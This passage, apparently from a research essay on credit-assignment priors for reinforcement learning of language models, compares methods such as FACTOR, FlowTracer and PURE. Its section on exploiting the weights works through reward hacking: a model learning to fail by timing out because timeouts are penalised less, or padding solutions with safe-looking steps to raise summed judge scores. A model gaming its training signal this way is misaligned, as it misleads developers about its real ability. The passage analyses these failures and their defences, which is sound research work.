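In the 1,000-choice example, the milder weights require 19 trajectories when the candidates include the decisive choice and 1,989 when they do not, compared with 999 for uniform credit. Averaged over many problems, they require fewer trajectories than uniform credit only if the candidates include the decisive choice at least slightly more than half the time. Ten candidates picked at random would include it 1 per cent of the time, so the prior must be far better than chance, but it doesn't have to be nearly perfect.

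Adding trajectories also averages out the noise from uniform credit, but not the bias from a wrong weight. Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO fits this, since PPO's critic helped most at small batch sizes and lost its advantage at large ones. Priors should therefore help most when trajectories are long and take a lot of compute to generate.

The evidence is mixed on whether these methods help more with longer outputs. FACTOR's biggest gain came on ScienceWorld, where trajectories were longest. With longer responses, FlowTracer's gain over GRPO rose from 2.3 to 3.8 points for the 4B model but fell from 4.0 to 2.2 for the 8B model, although Dong and colleagues claim that it helps more as responses get longer.

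Letting the prior fade as evidence accumulates can limit the bias. FACTOR does this with its token shares, which it uses only from the 11th to the 49th of 150 training steps before going back to equal shares. A rat that has been ill only once can't do this. Engineers can also sample more trajectories, so a fair test would compare a prior with using the same amount of computing for more sampling. Ma and colleagues made that comparison for FACTOR as a whole, but not for a prior alone.

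### Exploiting the weights

A model in training writes the tokens that the credit weights apply to, so it can change those tokens, whereas a rat's suspicion of a poisonous food doesn't change the food.

A weight on an outcome-based update is harder to exploit than an added reward, because a wrong answer still lowers the probability of the tokens that led to it. But the model can learn to fail in ways that are penalised less. Suppose a program multiplies credit by 1 after a success or a wrong answer, and by 0.2 after a timeout, assuming that timeouts are usually the environment's fault. Two approaches each succeed half the time, but one fails with wrong answers and the other with timeouts. With a baseline of 0.5, the first gets an average credit of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The second gets 0.25 − 0.05 = +0.20, so training favours the approach that times out.

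Scores from a judge are riskier when the program adds them to the reward. If the program sums the judge's scores for each step, the model can raise its total by writing more safe-looking steps. Zhang describes PURE, a method that values a solution by its lowest-scoring step. Suppose a solution has three steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the last contains an error. Five more steps at 0.9 raise the sum from 2.0 to 6.5, but the minimum stays at 0.2.

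FACTOR is partly protected because its hindsight copy can move credit between the tokens of an action but can't change negative credit to positive. This protection wouldn't cover the timeout example if the weights applied to whole actions.

The experiments above mostly measure success on the task, which can rise while the model also picks up habits that the weights happen to reward. A more direct check would compare models trained with and without the weights at the same success rate, and count how often each produces whatever the weights reward, such as line breaks, rare words or timeouts. Until someone does this, the fourth premise has the least evidence.
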